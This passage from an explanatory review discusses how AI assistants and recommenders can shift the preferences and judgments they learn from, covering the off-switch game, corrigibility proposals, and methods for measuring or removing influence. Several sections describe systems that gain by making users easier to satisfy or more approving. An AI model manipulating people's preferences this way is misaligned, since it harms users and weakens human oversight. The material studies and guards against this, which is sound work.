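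They also proved that their guarantees depend on this restriction. In a simple game with three possible preferences and only two signals for expressing them, a correct guess earns one point. If an adversary can choose each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds, the person and the assistant can fall short of the best fixed strategy by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. An AI system that influences people differs from this adversary, which makes preferences as hard as possible to serve. A recommender, for example, would more likely make them easier to satisfy.

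Carroll and colleagues illustrate that incentive with a cooking game. A human player wants a high score but also prefers some tasks to others. The robot can block access to plates or onions, which pushes the player towards the other task and can change what she prefers. Delivering one plate takes as long as delivering three onions, so a robot that maximises her satisfaction at each moment has an incentive to make her prefer onions.

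In the trip example, suppose the assistant's influence has probability k of making her genuinely enjoy a trip she would otherwise have disliked. She approves the trips she will now enjoy, and the value of asking her depends on which of her preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Booking without asking | Asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she had before | 2 | 6 − 4k | 4(1 − k) |
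| Those she has now | 2 + 8k | 6 + 4k | 4(1 − k) |

The gain from asking a person shrinks at the same rate whether the assistant serves her earlier preferences or her present ones. But an assistant that serves her present preferences gains by changing them, as does one rewarded for approval, whereas an assistant that serves her earlier preferences loses. A developer can't use the off-switch theorem to decide which preferences the assistant should serve.

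Some researchers would prefer deference not to depend on what a system expects to learn. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Carey's reply to the off-switch game. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that programmers have correctly built one small module rather than the system's whole model of human preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes giving a system separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference, access to the off switch and truthfulness all ranked above the task.

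A system like Nayebi's could keep asking the traveller even if k were 1. She could still stop it, but she would approve every trip it proposed. The truthfulness goal should limit how far the system can mislead her about a trip, but might not prevent it from changing her tastes by choosing which trips she hears about.

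## How can an independent human signal be kept or recovered?

Asking people helps only if their answers contain information that did not come from the system. The simplest safeguard is to record people's judgments before they see the system's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project in which people and language models labelled multilingual text, with annotators seeing the models' labels only after giving their own. The project still benefited from the models, because an expert who later reviewed the disagreements found that the models' labels sometimes reflected things the annotators had overlooked.

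People's answers have to be recorded before they see anything that might sway them. If a streaming service displays a predicted score while a viewer is choosing a film, hiding the score when she rates it achieves little. Letting people study the evidence before they see the output is a weaker safeguard. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people who read background information before seeing a number gave estimates that were, on average, about 68% of the way from that number to the truth, compared with 51% for people who saw the number first. But the sitcom viewers described earlier were influenced about as much by a prediction they saw after the episode as by one they saw before it, so recording people's answers before they see a prediction is safer than just delaying the prediction.

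A first answer also lets researchers measure the AI's influence. If the viewer gives a film 2 stars, sees a prediction of 4 and changes her rating to 3, she has moved half the distance, so her influence weight is 0.5. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that without a first answer, researchers can't distinguish people who followed the AI from people who already agreed with it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adds that even with a first answer, they can't measure reliance if that answer matches the AI's.

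The measured weight of advice depends on the method and the circumstances. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). For a personal AI, the estimate was 0.55 by one method and 0.41 by another. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathologists seemed to rely on the AI more under time pressure. Committing to an answer first may make people resist advice more. If so, the measured weight understates the AI's influence in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a first answer.

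### What a first answer costs

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw its analysis from the start and scored 85%. The other answered alone first and scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering alone first added 57 seconds per case, which could also be due to chance, or 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

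The trial also found that doctors' answers influenced the AI. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A developer who wants independent judgments from both therefore has to hide the doctor's answers from the AI as well as the AI's from the doctor.

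Working without AI can also mean missing things. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, radiologists averaged 179 seconds per scan with an 88% detection rate without AI, and 136 seconds with a 97% detection rate with it. At 43 extra seconds per scan, reading 10,000 scans without AI to check its output would take a hospital about 120 extra hours. Reading a random 5% of them this way would take only six extra hours and would still show how often the AI and the radiologists disagree, though 500 scans may contain few examples of a rare mistake. Radiologists could look at the AI's output afterwards, so patients would still benefit from it.

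People may also pay less attention when they work alone. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers checked AI-generated video advertisements for mistakes in how the product looked. With AI findings hidden, one reviewer marked the product wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer's rate stayed between 50% and 61%. This does not prove that the assisted reviews were more accurate, because approving an AI finding automatically added a mark. But a tired reviewer's judgments are a weak check even when the AI findings are hidden, so developers should collect these judgments in short sessions.

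Delaying advice seems to make people more sceptical of it, whether or not it is right. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one experiment, some people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less often than people who saw it from the start, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also rejected some correct advice. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

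*Beyond AI advice* examines a procedure in which people never see the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. In a simulation using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten existing datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice, although it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who saw the advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. People working independently tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the tiebreaker often sided with it. A developer who wants to find the AI's errors should therefore keep the first person's answers, because the tiebreaker can overrule them, and could use the swap test to check those answers for an information advantage.

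The form that collects people's first answers should also offer "I don't know" as an option. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, paying people for accuracy when AI advice was present raised the share of "I don't know" answers from 1% to only 7%, so developers can't rely on incentives to restore these answers later.

Seeing evidence before an AI's answer may not make people better judges in the long run. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 552 American adults practised checking health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first and others saw the evidence first. About eight days later, the 474 who returned judged new claims without an AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first did no better, and their estimated performance was slightly worse. The groups' practice also differed in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate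 the effect of order.

### Changing the display

If people have to see the output before they judge, a developer can still try to reduce its influence. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran laboratory experiments that tested different ways of showing people a personalised prediction before they rated an item. Graphical displays biased the ratings less than numerical ones, but no display removed the bias completely.

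One reason was scale compatibility. A displayed "4.5" is already in the form of a rating, so a viewer can easily carry it over to her own, whereas she would have to translate a picture into a number. This explained only part of the bias. In the toy model, a display that lowered the influence weight from 0.35 to 0.2 would reduce the number of reports needed to match one uninfluenced report from about 2.4 to 1.6. That is a useful reduction from changing a screen, but a developer would still have to measure the remaining influence.

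Changing the display may help less when the output is in words. Schroeder and colleagues tried three formats for GPT-4's suggested labels, from a plain list after the text to a coloured highlight on each suggested answer, and annotators readily accepted the suggestions in all three.

A service can also let people decide whether to see the AI's output. Kokje and colleagues found that people who asked for the AI's verdict were more likely to follow it than people who saw it automatically. Giving people this choice would leave the developer with some uninfluenced answers, but mostly from people who felt sure enough not to ask, and they may differ from the rest in ways that matter.

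### Altering or hiding the output at random

A developer who can't prevent the influence can measure it by changing the output for randomly chosen users. Suppose a service adds one star to the predicted rating for half of a group of viewers and subtracts one star for the other half. In the toy model, each viewer's report moves by λ for every star of alteration. The average ratings of the two halves should therefore differ by 2λ, and the estimate of the influence weight is

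λ = (average rating after raised predictions − average rating after lowered predictions) / 2

With 400 ratings, each half contains 200. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, each average has a standard error of 1/√200, or about 0.07. The standard error is 0.1 for the difference between the averages and 0.05 for half that difference. The developer therefore learns λ to within about ±0.1, or two standard errors, with 95% confidence. Precision improves with the square root of the number of ratings and in proportion to the size of the alteration. If the developer altered predictions by only half a star, they would need 1,600 ratings for the same precision.

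The calculation assumes that the pull is proportional to the alteration, as *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* found over the range it tested. It also gives only an average across people, and estimating one person's weight from 40 of her ratings would leave a margin of error of about ±0.3.

Once the developer knows λ, dividing the observed gap between ratings and predictions by 1 − λ recovers the system's error. The estimate becomes less precise as the influence gets stronger. If λ is 0.35 and ratings fall 0.65 stars below the predictions, the estimated error is one star, and an uncertainty of ±0.1 in λ puts it between 0.87 and 1.18 stars. If λ is 0.9, the same one-star error produces a gap of only 0.1 stars. The same uncertainty then puts λ between 0.8 and 1, so the true error could be half a star or any larger amount. Measuring the influence is therefore most useful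 when it is moderate.

A developer might use altered predictions to measure the pull, λ, and hide predictions from a random group to look for mistakes. That group's ratings show the system's full error without any correction for λ, but they are a poor way to estimate λ. If a service overestimates enjoyment of slow films by half a star, and 200 people rate with the prediction and 200 without it, the margin of error on λ is about ±0.3. If the service's errors average out to zero, comparing the two groups' average ratings reveals nothing about λ.

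Both of these measure the effect of a number on the screen, which is mostly a report shift. To measure how months of recommendations affect what people like, the service would have to treat a random group differently for months. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) shows why this matters with a toy example of a film service. The service recommends films based on past ratings, which depend partly on its past recommendations, and it wrongly treats two users with different tastes as having the same taste. Recommending films at random avoids the problem, but people would have to watch many films they dislike. A service could randomize recommendations for only a small group, or randomize only one recommendation in twenty.

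### The ethics of altered outputs

A company that alters a prediction gives the user false information about its estimate. If the prediction is about a sitcom, the worst likely result is that the user wastes half an hour. Altering an estimate that somebody was about to rely on for a medical decision would be hard to justify, however useful the measurement. Everett and colleagues obtained the doctors' consent and used written cases based on real patients, so no patient depended on their answers. Researchers could test altered medical advice in the same way.

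Hiding a prediction deceives nobody, although it may withhold useful information. It is the better choice when the developer mainly wants to find errors.

Consent removes much of the objection to altering predictions but can distort the measurement. The pull depends on how reliable a recommender seems, so if a service warns users that one prediction in ten is false, they may discount all of them. The developer would then underestimate λ for users who hadn't seen the warning. For films and music, a reasonable compromise is to ask for general consent to occasional experiments without saying which predictions are involved. The service could reveal the alterations afterwards and invite people to change their ratings, which would show how much of the pull they can undo once they know about it.

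Smaller alterations are easier to defend. If a system's estimate is between 3 and 4 stars, showing 3.2 to one person and 3.8 to another misleads neither by much. With alterations of ±0.3 stars, a service would need about 4,400 ratings to match the precision of 400 ratings with alterations of ±1, but 4,400 is not many for a large service.

### Removing the influence from existing ratings

Many developers have years of ratings but no record of any experiment. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) tried to recover people's own preferences from a single snapshot of such ratings. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of two tables, one of the ratings people would have given anyway and one of the recommender's contribution. They acknowledge that nobody can separate the two without further assumptions, because any rating could belong to either.

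Their solution is to assume a particular kind of recommender. It recommends items similar to those a user has rated highly, some users accept, and the new ratings make those items look more similar still. Each round of this feedback strengthens patterns that were already in the data. Sinha and colleagues break the ratings into separate patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one war film to like others, and measure the strength of each. If a pattern's original strength is s, its observed strength is

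s / (1 − αs²)

where α, between 0 and 1, stands for how readily people accept recommendations. With α at 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67, but one of strength 0.9 grows to 4.7. Solving the equation for s gives the original strength, and adding the shrunken patterns back together gives an estimate of the original ratings.

The method needs these assumptions:

- The recommender works through similarity between items, in the way just described.
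- A user's actual decisions to follow recommendations can be replaced by an average probability.
- Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same as they would have been without the recommender.
- A single number, α, describes the feedback in every round.
- The feedback weakens from round to round, so that it never overwhelms people's own preferences.

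The third assumption would fail if a service had raised almost everyone's ratings of ambient music. The last assumption excludes the case that matters most here, where the system's influence dominates.

Sinha and colleagues then scored twelve datasets by the share of ratings that seemed to show a recommender's influence. Two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender scored about 0.04 and 0.05, Netflix scored 0.27, and three sets from the film site MovieLens scored from 0.28 to 0.38. In an experiment with songs, the score was 0.15 when people could see how often others had downloaded each song and 0.11 when they could not. These results suggest that the method detects real feedback. But beer and wine ratings scored higher than food ratings. The researchers did not expect this, and tentatively attributed it to features such as a wine's age or a beer's strength. Ordinary shared tastes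 can apparently look like a recommender's influence. The researchers also did not check the recovered ratings against what any real user would have said without recommendations, so the scores are better evidence that recommendations affected a dataset than that the method can undo the effect.

### Predicting preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict, before a recommender is released, how it will change people's preferences. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates each user's current preferences from her history and predicts her next choice. The developer can then use the model to simulate how her preferences would change under a new recommender.

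A simulation can't show which preference changes are bad, so Carroll and colleagues pick some that they consider reasonably safe and penalise the recommender for departing from them. They use two reference points, the user's initial preferences and the preferences she would develop if she saw random recommendations, which they call her natural shifts. They reward the recommender for offering items that suit her present, initial and naturally shifted preferences.

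They tested this on simulated users, with a recommender that could make people easier to satisfy by changing what they liked.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Trained for long-term engagement only | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural shifts | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender gave users things they had come to like but would not have valued at all earlier. The penalty avoided this but reduced engagement somewhat.

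In that test, the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed. When they had to learn this from past choices, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the learned model overestimated the other recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A developer could use such a model to rank recommenders, but should be wary of using it to decide whether one is safe.

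The method requires the developer to know how people's preferences lead to their choices. If users click on a film partly because the site displays a high predicted score, and the model leaves out the score, it will count a report shift as a preference shift. Carroll and colleagues found that a moderately wrong assumption about how people choose did little damage, and that it made the model worse at predicting choices, which a developer could detect. The method also needs records from varied recommenders. If every past recommender pushed people towards the same music, the records contain no evidence of how their tastes would have developed otherwise. Random recommendations are also only a stand-in for life without the service, where friends and radio stations do not choose music at random.

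### Learning from what people would have said

These methods estimate an influence and then correct for it or penalise it. Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to stop a system from gaining anything by influencing the answers it learns from. In their example, an agent takes its goal from a message in an envelope. If the goal is whatever somebody wrote an hour ago, the agent can't affect it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. But if the goal is what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, forging a message is pointless, because a forgery is no evidence of what the person would have written.

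The general method replaces "not switched on" with a fixed default policy, π, which is a rule for what the agent would have done. For each way the world might be, μ, the designer works out which histories, h, the default policy could have led to, and what goal, R, the original learning process would have inferred from each:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

The sum runs over all the histories, and the agent's real actions do not appear in it. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, meaning that the agent's actions can help it find out which world it is in but can't change the right answer.

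Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in the small grid where an agent could ask either parent about its career. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the right goal was whatever she would say.

| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's reward by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent's reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
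| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent went directly to the stethoscope instead of avoiding the question. In the last row, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and it did badly whenever the mother would have disagreed.

Much depends on the default. If the designers had chosen a walk to the father as the default, his answer would have been the right one. For a streaming service, the default might be to play music at random for a year, and the goal would then be to satisfy the preferences a listener would have had after that year. The method ignores any changes the service causes, even if the listener came to understand the music better and would be glad of them. It also removes only the incentive to influence her as a way of changing the service's goal,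 so the service could still influence her for other reasons or by accident.

It is also unclear how a real system would find out what people would have said. The agents in the grid had the probability of each parent giving each answer, but a developer would have to estimate from data what a listener would say after a year of random music, perhaps using a group of users who actually had such a year. If the system could influence that group or choose which data to collect, it could affect the estimate, though not the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a learning process people can modify while the system is running is almost certainly riggable. A designer who wants to rule out influence completely must settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" somebody, and gives up some freedom to correct the system later.

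### When nobody is unexposed

An independent signal is hardest to keep or recover when nearly everyone has used the service for years. A blind rating is then independent of the prediction the service is about to show, but not of the thousands of earlier recommendations. People who never signed up may have friends who did, or may listen to radio stations that follow the service's charts, so no group remains to show what people would have liked without the service.

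Randomly altering the system's outputs still works without an unexposed group. In the example with 400 ratings, every viewer saw a prediction. The experiment measures how strongly people respond to the system today, but not how much it has already influenced them.

A service can also withdraw its output from randomly chosen users for some months. If their ratings drift away from other users' ratings, the size of the drift shows how much of the influence needed constant reinforcement. In the political persuasion experiments, at least a third of the shift remained after a month, so even a long break might not return people to where they began. If the ratings don't drift, the system may have had no effect or a permanent one.

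Earlier records are the most direct evidence of what people used to prefer. Many services could look up the ratings people gave when they signed up, before they received any recommendations. These records cover only items that existed then, and people's preferences would have changed somewhat even without the service. But a developer could use them to test methods that recover earlier preferences from later ratings. If a method can't reconstruct a user's first ratings of a genre from her later ones, nobody should trust it where no early ratings exist.

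Differences in exposure can partly replace a missing control group. If a service launched in one country two years before another, or promoted ambient music to some users more than others for reasons unrelated to their tastes, the developer can compare people with more and less exposure and extrapolate to none. The result depends heavily on how the effect builds up. Suppose people start at 2 stars for ambient music, and each daily hour of listening closes half of the remaining gap to the service's prediction of 4. People who listen for one hour a day give it 3 stars, and those who listen for two hours give it 3.5. A straight line through these points puts the rating without exposure at 2.5 instead of 2. If the developer can only compare people who listen for four and five hours, the estimate rises to about 3.6, because their ratings have already moved most of the way to 4. The comparison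 also fails if people listen more because they already liked the music.

Later outcomes can provide an independent signal when the system has little control over them. If a chatbot persuades people that a tax will shorten hospital waits, the waiting times will eventually show whether it was right, even if everyone believed it. For tastes, the nearest equivalent is what people choose when the service isn't prompting them, such as which concerts they pay for or which albums they put on at a friend's house. If a listener rates ambient music highly but never chooses it herself, her ratings have probably changed more than her taste. If she does choose it, she likes it now, but we can't tell from her choice whether she would have liked jazz more if the service had played it to her.

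Without early records or any variation in what people saw, we can't tell even from a perfect record of present tastes whether a service discovered what its users liked or taught them to like it. A developer can easily prevent this problem before launch by saving people's first judgments and keeping a small random group away from the system's output. It may be impossible to recreate that group after everybody has used the system for ten years.
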